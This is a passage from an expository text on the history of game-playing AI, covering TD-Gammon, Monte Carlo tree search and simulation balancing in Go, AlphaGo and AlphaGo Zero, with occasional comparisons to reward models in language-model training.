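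### TD-Gammon and the opening slot

The networks with features became TD-Gammon. *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* (Tesauro, 1995) lists its results against some of the world's best players. Version 1.0 lost 13 points over 51 games in 1991. Version 2.0, which had trained for longer and looked a little way ahead, lost 7 points over 38 games in 1992, and version 2.1 lost 1 point over 40 games against the former world champion Bill Robertie. Matches this short involve a lot of luck, but Robertie's analysis put version 2.1 within a few hundredths of a point per game of the best humans.

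TD-Gammon also changed how experts played. The best-known case concerns the opening rolls 2-1, 4-1 and 5-1. A player can "slot" by using the 1 to move a checker to the 5-point, a valuable place to build a block, and hope to add a second checker on the next turn. Slotting is risky because 15 of the opponent's 36 possible rolls hit the lone checker. The safer alternative is to "split", using the 1 to separate the two rearmost checkers. According to *Playing the Slot-or-Split Rolls* (Robertie, 2006), players had split with a 2-1 for at least 150 years before the 1970s. By the end of that decade, slotting was so dominant that a player could go a whole tournament without seeing anyone split with these rolls.

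In 1992 Robertie published an analysis in which TD-Gammon compared slotting and splitting using rollouts, the backgammon term for playouts. Splitting did better. Some leading players tried it and won tournaments, and in 1995 Tesauro wrote that slotting had almost disappeared from tournament play.

Some top players were not convinced, because when the opponent hits the slotted checker, the game often turns into a back game. The early programs played back games badly, so their rollouts might have made slotting look worse than it was. Woolsey (1995), in *Opening Rolls*, gave the same warning, although he was one of TD-Gammon's strongest admirers. He rated slotting and splitting about equal for 2-1, and splitting clearly better for 4-1.

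The sceptics turned out to be partly right. As later programs improved at back games, Robertie reports, their estimates for slotting rose with all three rolls. Slotting became the preferred play for 2-1, while splitting remained better for 4-1 and very slightly better for 5-1. Rollouts in Keith's *How to Play the Opening Rolls* (2006) give these average results, in points per game:

| Roll | Slot | Split |
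|---|---|---|
| 2-1 | +0.0088 | +0.0045 |
| 4-1 | −0.0063 | +0.0024 |

Robertie calls the difference for 4-1 substantial, but in Keith's figures it is less than a hundredth of a point, and Keith thought stronger programs might one day reverse it. The Gammon Press' *Split or slot in the Opening* (2021) argues that copying the computers' opening moves did little harm in itself. Concluding that slotting was nearly always wrong did more harm, because it led players to miss strong slotting plays later in the game.

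The experts had been wrong to slot with all of these rolls, and self-play exposed the error. But self-play also had a bias. A network trained on its own games learns what a position is worth when that network plays it, so if it plays back games badly, it will undervalue every move that might lead to one. More rollouts with the same program would not have removed this bias, because every rollout would have included the same bad play.

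A larger correction concerned a play in the final of the 1988 World Cup of Backgammon. Joe Sylvester, then the highest-rated player in the world, played a 4-4 in the obvious way, and three leading commentators approved. TD-Gammon selected a play that used half the roll to advance the rear checkers. In its rollouts, this play gained nearly a tenth of a point, more than ten times the difference in either opening. Most experts accepted the result, although the rollouts came from the same program that had proposed the move.

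### Was it self-play or the learning method?

In *Why did TD-Gammon Work?*, Pollack and Blair argued that TD(λ) contributed little to TD-Gammon's success. They trained a network with 20 hidden units and 3,980 weights by a much cruder form of self-play. Their program added random noise to the current champion's weights to create a challenger, then played the two against each other. If the challenger won at least three games out of four, the champion's weights moved 5% of the way towards the challenger's. Later in training, the challenger had to win five out of six, and then seven out of eight.

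Pollack and Blair tested their network against Pubeval, a program that Tesauro had trained on expert preferences. Their network won about a third of its games after 20,000 rounds and 40% after 100,000, and their best players reached about 45%. They judged this to be roughly the level of Tesauro's 1991 networks, which nobody had yet tested against Pubeval.

In *Comments on "Co-Evolution in the Successful Learning of Backgammon Strategy"*, Tesauro (1998) reported that his self-play networks won 50.7% of their games against Pubeval with 10 hidden units, 55.7% with 20 and 60.2% with 40. He estimated that the gap between his 20-unit network and Pollack and Blair's was about as large as the gap between an average player and a world-class one. When he repeated their experiment, he reached only 41%, and the weights stayed so small that the network was in effect adding up separate values for each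 feature of the board. Pubeval also does this, so a method that used the hidden units should have beaten it.

Self-play alone did not guarantee a better evaluation than training on expert choices. Pollack and Blair's program used the results of several games to accept or reject a single random change to thousands of weights, whereas TD(λ) corrected the estimate for every position in a game. In *Co-Evolution in the Successful Learning of Backgammon Strategy* (1998), Pollack and Blair acknowledged that TD(λ) gave some advantage but argued that much of the success came from backgammon itself.

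They had good evidence for that. They played out positions from their network's games and found that each side's chance of winning usually stayed between about 15% and 85% for as long as the two sides could still hit each other. Almost every move could affect the result, so even a weak player's games contained useful information. The dice also force a self-play program into a wide variety of positions and help even random games come to an end. Chess, checkers and Go have no dice, so a program that trains against itself in those games can keep repeating a narrow range of play, as Arthur Samuel found with his checkers program in the 1950s.

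## Go before AlphaGo: why better move choice gave worse evaluation

Chess and backgammon programmers had workable evaluation functions early on and spent decades improving them, but Go programmers tried for about thirty years to write a good one and failed. From 2006 the leading Go programs instead evaluated a position with playouts, finishing the game from that position thousands of times with quick, partly random moves. Human game records helped to choose those moves, but researchers soon found that using a policy that played better Go in the playouts could make the evaluations worse.

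### Why hand-written evaluation failed

Go players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid, usually 19×19. Stones never move, but a player captures a connected block by occupying every empty point next to it. The player who controls more of the board at the end wins.

Chess methods failed in Go mainly because Go positions are hard to evaluate, and only partly because there are so many possible games. On a 9×9 board, Go has fewer legal positions than chess and a similar number of moves per turn, as Coulom points out in *Efficient Selectivity and Backup Operators in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (2006), yet chess-style programs still lost to experienced players. Counting pieces and legal moves gives a reasonable estimate in chess, but Gelly and Silver (2011), in *Monte-Carlo tree search and rapid action value estimation in computer Go*, call such measures "next to worthless in Go". A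 large group of stones may be worth nothing because the opponent is certain to capture it later. Shannon's remedy of evaluating only quiet positions doesn't help much, since most Go positions are unsettled even when no capture is available.

Programmers responded by adding more knowledge. They typed in thousands of patterns, sometimes with years of work by expert players, and wrote local searches to find which groups could survive. The strongest of these programs reached about 6 kyu on a popular Go server. (Amateur ranks run from 30 kyu for beginners up to 1 kyu, then from 1 dan to 7 dan.) Gelly and Silver think the knowledge was hard to encode because professionals often choose moves by a feeling they can't turn into rules.

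### Judging a position by playing it out

A finished game of Go is easy to score under the rules. Brügmann's *Monte Carlo Go* (1993) proposed choosing the move with the best average result in random playouts. His program was barely better than a beginner. According to the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026), Bouzy and Helmstetter tried again in 2003 and found that a program could choose fairly reasonable moves this way without any evaluation function.

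The breakthrough came in 2006, when Coulom's program Crazy Stone combined playouts with a search tree. This method, Monte Carlo tree search, repeats four steps:

1. Starting from the current position, the program follows moves through the tree of positions it has stored, favoring those that have done well so far.
2. When it reaches a position outside the tree, a fast playout policy chooses moves for both sides until the game ends.
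3. The program scores the final position and updates the record of every stored position it passed through.
4. It adds one new position to the tree.

MoGo, a program that followed soon after, used a rule called UCT for the first step. It picks the move with the highest value of

W/N + C × √(log T / N)

where N is the number of times the program has tried the move, W is the number of those playouts it won, T is the total number of playouts through the position, and C is a constant. Suppose C is 0.5 and T is 1,000. A move with 60 wins in 100 tries scores 0.60 + 0.13 = 0.73, while one with 5 wins in 10 tries scores 0.50 + 0.42 = 0.92. The program tries the second move next, because it knows less about it.

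With unlimited playouts, UCT's values converge on the result of perfect play. In practice, a program visits most positions in its tree only a few times, so its evaluations depend heavily on the playout policy.

Random moves can help evaluate a Go position even though the game involves no chance. *The Grand Challenge of Computer Go* (Gelly, Schoenauer and colleagues, 2012) considers a policy that plays the best move in 90% of positions and a worse one in the rest. Without randomness, the policy always plays the same moves from a given position, so any mistake in that sequence affects every playout. Random variation spreads the playouts over many continuations, which reduces the effect of any single mistake. It also separates positions that are easy to win from those that require precise play.

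On a server where programs play one another on the 9×9 board, the best-known pattern-based programs were rated about 1800 Elo in 2006. MoGo and Crazy Stone reached about 2500 in 2007. On the full board, the program Zen later reached 4 dan, which put it in the top 5% of ranked players on its server.

### Human moves as pattern ratings

MoGo played better when its playouts followed a few hand-written rules than when they were completely random. If the opponent's last move threatened to capture some stones, the playout policy tried to save them. Otherwise it looked for a move next to the opponent's that matched one of a few simple patterns, then for a capture anywhere, and then played at random. Wang and Gelly's *Modifications of UCT and sequence-like simulations for Monte-Carlo Go* (2007) reports that, with 70,000 playouts per move, these rules raised MoGo's win rate against GNU Go, a traditional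 program, from 41% to 80%. But using the same patterns to find good moves all over the board made the evaluations less accurate. Realistic local exchanges seemed to matter more than good individual moves.

Coulom's 2007 method learned its patterns from human games by treating each move as a team of features, such as its distance from the edge or whether it rescues threatened stones. Each feature has a strength γ, and multiplying the strengths of a move's features gives the strength of the move. The probability that a player picks move i is

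P(i) = γ_i / (γ_1 + γ_2 + … + γ_n)

This is the Bradley–Terry model extended from two options to n. With two moves and r = log γ, it reduces to the formula for reward models. In Coulom's example, a move rescues newly threatened stones and is close to the edge and to the last two moves. Its strength is 11.37 × 1.49 × 2.84 × 3.08 × 1.41, or about 209. If there were 100 other legal moves, each with a strength of 1, the model would give this move a probability of 209/309, or 68%.

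Coulom trained his model on 652 games (131,939 moves) that strong players had played on an internet server. In games from the following month, its top-rated move matched the human's 34.9% of the time, a higher rate than most earlier systems achieved.

The ratings made Crazy Stone much stronger. On the 9×9 board, its win rate against GNU Go rose from 38% to 68% when Coulom used simple versions of the patterns in the playouts, and to 91% when he also used the full set to decide which moves to search first. On the 19×19 board, Crazy Stone won none of its 192 games when the patterns were used only in the playouts, and 37.5% when they also guided the search.

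### The playout paradox

*Combining Online and Offline Knowledge in UCT* (Gelly and Silver, 2007) tested whether a stronger policy would improve playouts beyond what human patterns had achieved. It used a value function for 9×9 Go that scored positions by adding up weights for small patterns of stones. The function had learned from self-play by temporal difference learning, the method behind TD-Gammon. Policies based on it, with little or no randomness, won more than 90% of their games against MoGo's hand-written playout policy.

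They then put the policies into the same search program, with 5,000 playouts per move, and played several thousand games against GNU Go.

| Playout policy | Wins against GNU Go |
|---|---|
| Random moves | 8.9% |
| Learned from self-play | 9.4% |
| MoGo's hand-written rules | 48.6% |

The learned policy was far better at Go than MoGo's rules, but hardly better than random moves for evaluating positions. It was nearly thirty times slower, but that can't explain the result because each program got the same number of playouts. A badly chosen amount of randomness can't explain it either, since Gelly and Silver used the setting that gave the most accurate evaluations.

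Gelly and Silver also checked the evaluations directly by running 1,000 playouts from each of 200 positions that people had labeled with the correct result, then comparing the average with the label. The learned policies never came close to the accuracy of MoGo's rules, although they were still the stronger players in full games from the same positions. Gelly and Silver suggest that every policy has its own bias, which can skew its playouts towards an outcome that good play would make unlikely.

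The learned values were useful elsewhere in the program. When Gelly and Silver used them as starting estimates for new moves in the search tree, the win rate of an improved version of MoGo against a stronger setting of GNU Go rose from 60% to 69%. A bad starting estimate does limited harm because playout results gradually replace it, whereas a bias in the playout policy affects those results.

### Strength and balance

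Silver and Tesauro (2009), in *Monte-Carlo Simulation Balancing*, explained the paradox by separating two properties of a playout policy. Let V*(s) be the result of perfect play from position s. A move at step t changes this value by

δ_t = V*(s_{t+1}) − V*(s_t)

A perfect move has δ = 0. Black's mistakes lower the value and White's raise it. A policy is strong if its individual errors are small, which they measure by

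J = average of δ²

A policy is balanced if its errors cancel out over a playout. For a playout of T moves, the imbalance is

B = average over positions of (average over playouts of δ_1 + δ_2 + … + δ_T)²

J squares each error before averaging, so errors in opposite directions can't cancel. B adds the errors up first. Their sum is the final result minus V*(s), so B is the mean squared difference between the average playout result and the correct value. J and B are both zero for a perfect policy, but among imperfect policies, a lower J doesn't guarantee a lower B.

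Silver and Tesauro illustrate this with an artificial game of 100 moves that starts level. In one version, the first player loses an average of 0.1 points per move and the second loses 0.2. With 50 moves each, they lose 5 and 10 points, so the average playout ends 5 points in the first player's favor. In the other version, both players lose an average of 0.5 points per move. Each loses 25 points in total, so the average playout correctly ends level, matching the level start.

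The weaker players have a J ten times higher, since the errors follow an exponential distribution and their mean square is 0.5 rather than 0.05. Their individual playouts also typically miss the right answer by about 5 points, but averaging 100 playouts cuts that random error to about half a point. With the stronger players, averaging more playouts only brings the estimate closer to a 5-point lead that doesn't exist.

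In real playouts, the same policy moves for both sides, but its errors don't cancel if the position is harder for one side to play. Suppose a white group can survive only if White answers an attack at one point. A policy that knows how to attack but not how to defend will lose the group in almost every playout, and the program will count it as captured. A more random policy will sometimes miss the attack too, so the group will survive more often.

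### Training for balance

Silver and Tesauro's method trains a policy directly for balance. The program runs playouts from a position and compares their average result with a trusted value. If Black wins 40% of the playouts but should win 60%, the program adjusts the pattern weights to make Black win more often, in proportion to the gap. The moves that close the gap don't have to be good ones.

The experiments used 5×5 and 6×6 boards and policies with 107 weights. The trusted values came from Fuego, a strong free Go program, which ran 10,000 playouts from each position. For comparison, Silver and Tesauro trained one policy to imitate Fuego's moves and another by reinforcement learning to win games against itself. Because the first policy imitated a program, the experiments did not test imitation of people.

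They tested each policy as a player in its own right and as the playout policy in a simple search, which ran 100 playouts after every legal move and chose the move with the most wins. These are the Elo ratings on the 5×5 board:

| Training | Playing directly | In search |
|---|---|---|
| None (random moves) | 0 | 1031 |
| Imitation of Fuego | 671 | 1107 |
| Reinforcement learning, 20,000 games | 816 | 1234 |
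| Reinforcement learning, 100,000 games | 947 | 1159 |
| Balancing | 719 | 1367 |

Between 20,000 and 100,000 games of reinforcement learning, the policy gained 131 points when it chose moves directly, but the search that used it lost 75. Only the amount of training differed. The error in the policy's evaluations, measured against Fuego's values, fell until about 20,000 games and then rose. Silver and Tesauro think the policy became too predictable. The same pattern appeared on the 6×6 board, where direct strength rose from 531 to 850 and strength in search fell from 1104 to 1023.

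The game results were correct, but the training signal based on them was misleading for the search. The results measured how well the policy played, but the search needed the policy to evaluate positions.

Imitation and balancing both used Fuego's analysis and produced policies of similar strength when playing without search. In search, the balanced policy was 260 rating points stronger than the imitation policy, enough to win about 82% of games. Fuego's own playout rules, which programmers had developed for larger boards and which worked well there, were rated 689 in search, lower than random moves.

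### A test on the 9×9 board

These boards are tiny, and the method relied on a stronger program as a teacher. *Monte-Carlo Simulation Balancing in Practice* (Huang, Coulom and Lin, 2010) removed both limitations. It applied balancing to Huang's program Erica on the 9×9 board, and Erica supplied its own trusted values by running up to 100,000 playouts from each of 5,000 positions from its self-play games. Another researcher had earlier tried balancing on the 9×9 board and failed, possibly because of programming errors.

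The imitation policies used Coulom's pattern method. Each version of Erica played 1,000 games against Fuego with 3,000 playouts per move.

| Playout policy | Training data | Wins against Fuego |
|---|---|---|
| Random | None | 6.8% |
| Imitation | The same 5,000 positions from Erica's games | 40.9% |
| Imitation | 1.4 million positions from 150,000 19×19 games by strong human players | 68.9% |
| Balancing | 5,000 positions from Erica's games, with values | 77.9% |

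Neither comparison with imitation is entirely fair. The human games came from a larger board, and a few thousand moves are very little data for a model with more than 2,000 patterns. The 77.9% is the best result from a run that mostly stayed between 73% and 78%, although even the lower end of that range beats imitation of human players. Against GNU Go, with only 300 playouts per move, the lead shrank to 62.6% versus 59.3%.

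On the 19×19 board, the order reversed. The patterns from human games won 42.0% of games against GNU Go, while the weights balanced for 9×9 won 33.2%, or 41.2% after the researchers increased one weight by hand for the larger board. Each policy did better on the board size it was trained on, so these tests don't show which method would do better if both were trained on the same board size.

The weights help explain why good moves can make poor playouts. Many of the patterns that imitation rated highest were moves in a ko fight. A ko is a position where the players could recapture the same stone forever, so the rules forbid taking it back at once, and a player must first make a threat elsewhere. Strong players often fight kos and know how to follow up, but a simple playout policy doesn't, so it gains little from copying the opening move of the fight. Balancing gave high weights to some shapes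 that strong players almost never choose. One pattern ranked 11th under balancing and 1,847th under imitation. Huang and colleagues speculate that such ugly moves help playouts correctly determine whether a group survives.

Training for balance worked better than imitation on this board, but reducing the evaluation error didn't always lead to more wins. The error on the 5,000 training positions kept falling over 100 rounds, but Erica's win rate stopped improving after about 60.

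### Choosing well and judging well

Balance is harder to measure than Silver and Tesauro's formula suggests. In *Analyzing Simulations in Monte Carlo Tree Search for the Game of Go* (2013), Fernando and Müller removed one rule at a time from Fuego's 9×9 playout policy and counted the blunders that reversed who was winning. An even number of these leaves the original winner ahead, so it should indicate balance. Without the rule for saving threatened stones, playouts had an even number of blunders in 85 of 100 games, up from 72, but Fuego won only 18% of its games against the normal version. The count was misleading because both sides could overlook the same vital point for many turns, and each of those turns counted as a blunder.

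The average number of points a policy lost per move predicted its strength in search better, though not reliably. Removing Fuego's patterns raised this loss from 4.5 to 5.6 points, while removing the rule for saving stones raised it only to 4.8 but weakened the search more. Smaller errors still tend to help, particularly when the policy starts from random play. In Silver and Tesauro's experiment, every trained policy beat random moves in search. Evaluation got worse when training continued to improve the policy's play after its errors had stopped canceling.

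This problem came from judging who was winning with a policy trained to choose good moves, not from the source of the training signal, since the problem appeared with both self-play and imitation. An expert's move is good partly because of what the expert will do next, and a record of the move doesn't include that. Human games were still valuable for deciding which moves to search. AlphaGo later took this use much further, though it still relied partly on playouts to evaluate positions.

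Developers usually test a reward model by how often it agrees with people's choices between pairs of answers, a measure much like Coulom's 34.9%. High agreement doesn't show that the model's scores will be reliable once a language model is optimized against them. Researchers have since found that a more accurate reward model can be less effective for training.

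## AlphaGo: human games for choosing moves, self-play for judging positions

Earlier Go programs relied on playouts to judge positions, so their evaluations contained whatever bias the playout policy had. DeepMind's AlphaGo added a value network that judges a position directly. Its developers trained a network on human moves, improved a copy of it through self-play, and trained the value network on the improved copy's games. During a game, the original network, trained only on human moves, proposed moves, and the value network helped judge the positions they led to.

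In October 2015 AlphaGo beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0, becoming the first program to defeat a professional on the full board without a handicap. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, 4–1.

### Predicting human moves

Silver and colleagues began with about 30 million positions from 160,000 games that strong players had played on an internet server. A 13-layer network took the board as input, much like a small image, and learned to give a high probability to the move the human had chosen. Its best version predicted 57.0% of the moves in test positions, compared with 44.4% for the best rival system.

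The developers also trained a much simpler policy on 8 million human positions from another server, for use in playouts. It predicted only 24.2% of moves but chose a move in 2 microseconds, while the network took 3 milliseconds.

They then compared networks of different sizes with the one AlphaGo used in its match against Fan Hui. Each network played once by choosing moves directly and once as part of AlphaGo's search:

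| Network | Human moves predicted | Wins playing directly | Wins in search | Time per position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 54.6% | 36% | 53% | 2.8 ms |
| Match version | 55.4% | 50% | 50% | 4.8 ms |
| Large | 55.9% | 67% | 55% | 7.1 ms |
| Large, averaged over 8 rotations and reflections of the board | 57.0% | 69% | 5% | 55.3 ms |

When the network chose moves without search, a gain of 1.3 percentage points in its accuracy at predicting human moves nearly doubled its win rate. Deep Thought's developers had found no such reliable link between agreement with experts and playing strength. When used in search, the most accurate version of the network lost almost every game because it took more than eleven times as long per position as the match version.

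### Improving the policy with game results

A copy of the human-fitted network then played about 1.3 million games against randomly chosen earlier versions of itself. Varying the opponent kept it from learning tricks that worked only against its latest version. After each batch of games, the training algorithm made moves from won games more likely and those from lost games less likely. The training took one day on 50 graphics processors.

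The new policy won more than 80% of its games against the policy trained on human games. Without looking ahead, it also won 85% of its games against Pachi, the strongest open-source Go program, which ran 100,000 playouts per move. The best earlier network trained only on human moves had won 11% of its games against Pachi.

### Why the first value network memorized results

The developers first tried training the value network on the human games to predict the winner from each position. The average squared difference between its prediction and the result was 0.19 on the training games but 0.37 on games it had not seen, so it had largely memorized who won the training games.

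Silver and colleagues attribute this to the similarity of positions within a game. Each position differs from the next by a single stone, but all of them are labeled with the same result. A network that learns to recognize the game can therefore predict the result from any of its positions without learning to judge them. The 30 million positions contained only 160,000 separate results. Move prediction had less of this problem because each position was labeled with its own move.

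To get more independent results, the developers generated over 30 million self-play games and took one position from each:

1. The human-fitted policy played the opening moves, up to a randomly chosen point in the game.
2. The program played one legal move completely at random.
3. The policy improved by self-play took over both sides and finished the game.
4. The position just after the random move went into the training set, labeled with the final result.

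The first two steps made the positions more varied. The value network trained on this set had nearly the same error on new games as on its training games:

| Training games | Separate results | Training error | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 160,000 | 0.19 | 0.37 |
| Self-play | 30 million | 0.226 | 0.234 |

There were too few human games, but their results were just as correct as the self-play ones, because the rules decided who won in both sets. The two test errors also come from different collections of games, which may not be equally easy to predict. A direct test of whether the source matters would be to train one network on human games and another on the same number of self-play games, but Silver and colleagues do not report one. As with Tesauro's backgammon networks, the practical advantage of self-play was that it could supply more games.

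What the value network learned from self-play carried over to human games. On positions from expert games, it predicted the result more accurately than playouts with the fast policy. It was nearly as accurate as playouts with the much stronger self-play policy, using 15,000 times less computation.

### Why the weaker policy worked better in search

Like MoGo's search, AlphaGo's gives a bonus to moves it has tried less often, but the bonus also depends on the policy network:

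bonus = c × P × √T / (1 + N)

Here P is the probability that the policy network gives the move. As before, N is the number of times the search has tried that move, and T is the total number of tries for all moves from the position. The developers set the constant c to 5 for the match against Fan Hui. The search adds the bonus to the move's average evaluation, which ranges from −1 to +1.

Suppose the search has passed through a position 100 times. A move with a probability of 0.4 that it has already tried 60 times gets a bonus of 5 × 0.4 × 10 / 61, or about 0.33. An untried move with a probability of 0.01 gets 5 × 0.01 × 10, or 0.5, so the search may well try it next. If the untried move's probability is only 0.0001, its bonus is 0.005, and it would take a million passes through the position to raise it to 0.5. (AlphaGo also adjusts the network's probabilities, which this example ignores.)

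The developers tried both policy networks in this role, and the human-fitted one worked better, even though it lost more than 80% of its direct games against the other. Silver and colleagues give no figures for how much better it worked, but they presume the reason is that people choose a varied set of promising moves, while reinforcement learning concentrates on the single best one. This is plausible because, under the formula, a policy that puts almost all its probability on one wrong move makes the search slow to look at others. Imitating thousands of players, who often choose different moves in similar positions, keeps several options open.

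The order was reversed for judging positions. AlphaGo's value network worked better when it was trained on the results of games played by the self-play policy than on the results of games played by the human-fitted policy. Programs played both sets of games, so a shortage of human records doesn't explain the difference. The comparison suggests that a game's result is more informative about a position when stronger players finish the game.

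The policy fitted to human games influenced which moves AlphaGo's search looked at first, but AlphaGo could still play a move that the policy rated as unlikely. In game two against Lee Sedol, its move 37 surprised nearly all the commentators. Dean (2026) writes in *AlphaGo, Ten Years Later* that the policy gave the move about a 1 in 10,000 chance of being a human's choice. AlphaGo played it and won the game. Hassabis (2026) recalls in *From games to biology and beyond* that about a hundred moves later the stone was in exactly the right place.

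### Mixing the value network with playouts

When the search reached a new position, AlphaGo evaluated it in two ways. The value network gave an estimate v, and the fast policy played the game out once to a result z of +1 or −1. The program combined them as

V = (1 − λ) × v + λ × z

with λ set to 0.5. If the network's estimate was 0.6 and the playout ended in a loss, the combined evaluation was 0.5 × 0.6 − 0.5 = −0.2. The search then averaged these evaluations over many positions.

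The developers tested versions of AlphaGo with parts removed. These are their Elo ratings, with five seconds per move:

| Evaluation | With the policy network | With a simpler pattern-based policy |
|---|---|---|
| Value network and playouts | 2890 | 2077 |
| Playouts only | 2416 | 1457 |
| Value network only | 2177 | 1655 |

When all versions used the policy network, the one that combined the value network with playouts won at least 95% of its games against versions that used only one of the two. The version with only playouts beat the version with only the value network in 61% of their games, a smaller lead than their ratings suggest. The value network was still good enough that AlphaGo without playouts was stronger than every other Go program in the test, the best of which was rated 1929.

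Silver and colleagues suggest that the two evaluations complement each other. The value network approximates the result of games between strong policies. A playout ends in a finished board that can be scored exactly, but its moves are weak. The two methods are probably wrong about different positions, so averaging them cancels some of the errors.

As the networks improved, the best mixture gave more and more weight to the value network. *Bayesian Optimization in AlphaGo* (2018) reports this shift and describes how DeepMind automatically tuned the search settings, including λ, by playing versions against each other. In two rounds of tuning before the match with Lee Sedol, the tuned version won 63.2% and 64.4% of its games, gains of about 100 Elo each.

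### Game four against Lee Sedol

AlphaGo won the first three games in Seoul. In the fourth, it held a strong position until Lee, playing White, made move 78 in the center, which commentators called brilliant. *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge* (Hassabis, 2016), DeepMind's log of the match, records that AlphaGo then made a mistake. Lee won after 180 moves.

Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, wrote during the match that AlphaGo had thought it was doing well until move 87. WGBH's *After three losses master go player scores a win against computer* (2016) quotes him clarifying that he meant only the output of the value network. The network gave AlphaGo about a 70% chance of winning at move 79 and then "dived on move 87". So for several moves after the mistake, the value network still favored AlphaGo, even though it was already in trouble.

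The value network may not have made the first error, however. *Michael Redmond on AlphaGo, Lee Sedol and Honinbo Shuwa* (Garlock, 2016) reports that Redmond, a top-ranked professional, went over the game with DeepMind staff and became convinced that move 78 did not work. *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (9p)* (AI Sensei, 2020) supports him, because the later engine KataGo keeps a comfortable lead in the same position. If a good reply existed, AlphaGo was still ahead after move 78, and an estimate of 70% was reasonable at that point. In that case, the first error was move 79, which was chosen by the whole search, including the policy network and the playouts as well as the value network.

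The human-fitted policy may have contributed. According to Google, DeepMind's data put the chance of move 78 being played at 1 in 10,000, the same as for move 37. A search guided by such a low probability would have explored the move very little. But once Lee had played it, AlphaGo could search from the new position, and it still chose the wrong reply. The DeepMind team was still trying to understand the mistake the next day.

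The value network's error came from training on self-play, which had taught it to predict who wins when AlphaGo's own policy finishes the game. If that policy rarely found sequences like Lee's, few training games would have shown them succeeding. This would be the same kind of bias that made early backgammon programs undervalue the opening slot, although DeepMind's accounts of the match do not confirm this explanation.

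In Sequoia Capital's interview *ReflectionAI founder Ioannis Antonoglou*, Antonoglou, one of AlphaGo's engineers, says that the team collected a set of such blind spots and tried several remedies. The most effective was a larger, better-designed network trained on more self-play, rather than on more human games. Strong human players were still useful for finding the weaknesses, and he says that playing the best of them was the only way to see where the program failed.

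Game five shows why such errors are hard to recognize during play. AlphaGo made an exchange that let a group of its stones die, which looked like another disaster. In *Challenge Match*, a commentary that DeepMind published, Fan calls the choice foolish from a human point of view, but he found in the program's data that its estimated chance of winning had barely changed. The estimate passed 70% within about ten moves, and AlphaGo won. Its confident evaluation was right this time, after being wrong in game four, but observers had no sure way to know that during the game.

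### Proposing and judging

AlphaGo used human moves mainly to learn which moves to consider, and the results of self-play games mainly to learn how to judge positions. A bad suggestion does less damage than a wrong evaluation, because the search evaluates a suggested move before playing it but relies directly on evaluations to choose the move.

Human games contributed a lot to AlphaGo's strength. Replacing the policy network with simpler patterns lowered AlphaGo's rating by 813 Elo points, while removing the value network lowered it by 474. Human games also affected how AlphaGo judged positions, since the playout policy imitated human moves and a policy trained on human games chose the openings for the value network's training games. But the rules of Go determined the result of every playout and training game. The later AlphaGo Zero used no human games.

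RLHF also starts from imitation, but it uses a reward model to judge outputs, whereas AlphaGo learned to judge positions from game results. AlphaGo is good evidence that human examples can guide a search to play well above human level. It did not test whether human judgment works for evaluating positions, because its developers never trained it on players' opinions about who was ahead.

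## AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero: learning without human games

In October 2017 DeepMind introduced AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that learned entirely from games against itself, starting with random moves. It won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol. Later that year AlphaZero used almost the same method to learn chess and shogi. These programs showed that superhuman play in board games does not require human examples. The 100–0 score is weaker evidence that human games had limited AlphaGo, because DeepMind also changed the network and the training method.

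### The training loop

AlphaGo Zero has a single network in place of AlphaGo's separate policy and value networks. For any position, the network gives each move a probability p and predicts the result as a value v between −1 and +1. The program uses no playouts. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, trained the network by repeating this cycle:

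1. The program plays against itself, starting with random weights. Before each move it runs a tree search of 1,600 steps, which takes about 0.4 seconds. As in AlphaGo, the probabilities guide the search and the values judge positions.
2. The search records how often it tried each move. The share of visits that each move received, π, is usually a much better guide to strong moves than the network's own probabilities. The program chooses its move from these shares, with some randomness early in the game for variety.
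3. When the game ends, the rules determine the winner. Each position gets a label z, which is +1 if the player to move went on to win and −1 if that player lost.
4. Training adjusts the network so that v moves closer to z and p moves closer to π.
5. After every 1,000 training steps, the new network plays 400 games against the best one so far. If it wins more than 55% of them, it takes over the job of generating games.

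The quantity that training minimizes is

loss = (z − v)² − Σ π log p + c‖θ‖²

where the sum runs over the moves, θ stands for the network's weights, and the last term is a small penalty on large weights. Suppose the search gives 70%, 20% and 10% of its visits to three moves that the network had rated at 30%, 50% and 20%. The network's value was 0.2, and the player to move won. The first term is (1 − 0.2)² = 0.64 and the second is 1.14. If the network had matched the search exactly, the second term would have been 0.80, the lowest possible for those visit shares.

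The cycle works because search plays much better than the network alone. In the final version, the network had a rating of 3,055 without search, while the full program reached 5,185. Each round of training moves some of the search's advantage into the network, so the next search starts from better probabilities and values. The network also learns from the game results, which are determined by the rules. Without those results, the search would optimize the network's own guesses, and the network would then learn those guesses back.

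The first AlphaGo's self-play training made every move in a won game more likely, including the bad ones. AlphaGo Zero's search gives each position its own target, so a bad move can get a low probability even if the player who made it won.

People still supplied the rules, a scoring method, the fact that rotating a Go board doesn't change the value of a position, and a network design from image recognition. The developers also tuned the search settings using a network from an earlier run. None of this included human judgments of which moves or positions are good.

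### The same network trained on human games

To compare self-play with human data, Silver and colleagues trained a second network with the same architecture to predict the moves and winners of human games from an internet server. They gave winner prediction only a hundredth of its normal weight in the loss, which kept the network from memorizing results as AlphaGo's first value network had done.

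The human-trained player was stronger at first, but AlphaGo Zero beat it within the first 24 hours of training. The researchers tested the networks on a separate collection of professional games. In the last column, always predicting an even game would give an error of 0.25.

| Network | Professional moves predicted | Error in predicting results |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on human games | 54.3% | 0.207 |
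| AlphaGo Zero, 3 days | 49.0% | 0.177 |
| AlphaGo Zero, 40 days, larger network | 51.3% | 0.180 |

The manuscript's main text states that the human-trained network was also better at predicting the results of professional games, but the figures in its table show that it was worse at this and better only at predicting professionals' moves.

A developer who chose between the first two networks by how often they matched professionals' moves would have picked the weaker player. Accuracy on human moves did not measure how useful a network would be once a search optimized against it. As in Tesauro's backgammon tests, a move better than the expert's counted as a miss. Silver and colleagues suggest that AlphaGo Zero may have learned a strategy "qualitatively different to human play".

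Agreement with human moves still tracked strength in some comparisons. The larger AlphaGo Zero network matched more professional moves than the smaller one and was also stronger. Among the first AlphaGo's human-trained networks, those that predicted human moves better also won more games when they played without search. Agreement seems to be a reasonable guide to strength only among networks that learned in the same way. Accuracy in predicting game results was a better guide when the source of training differed, since AlphaGo Zero predicted results better than the human-trained network did. However, the stronger version of AlphaGo Zero predicted them slightly less accurately than the weaker one.

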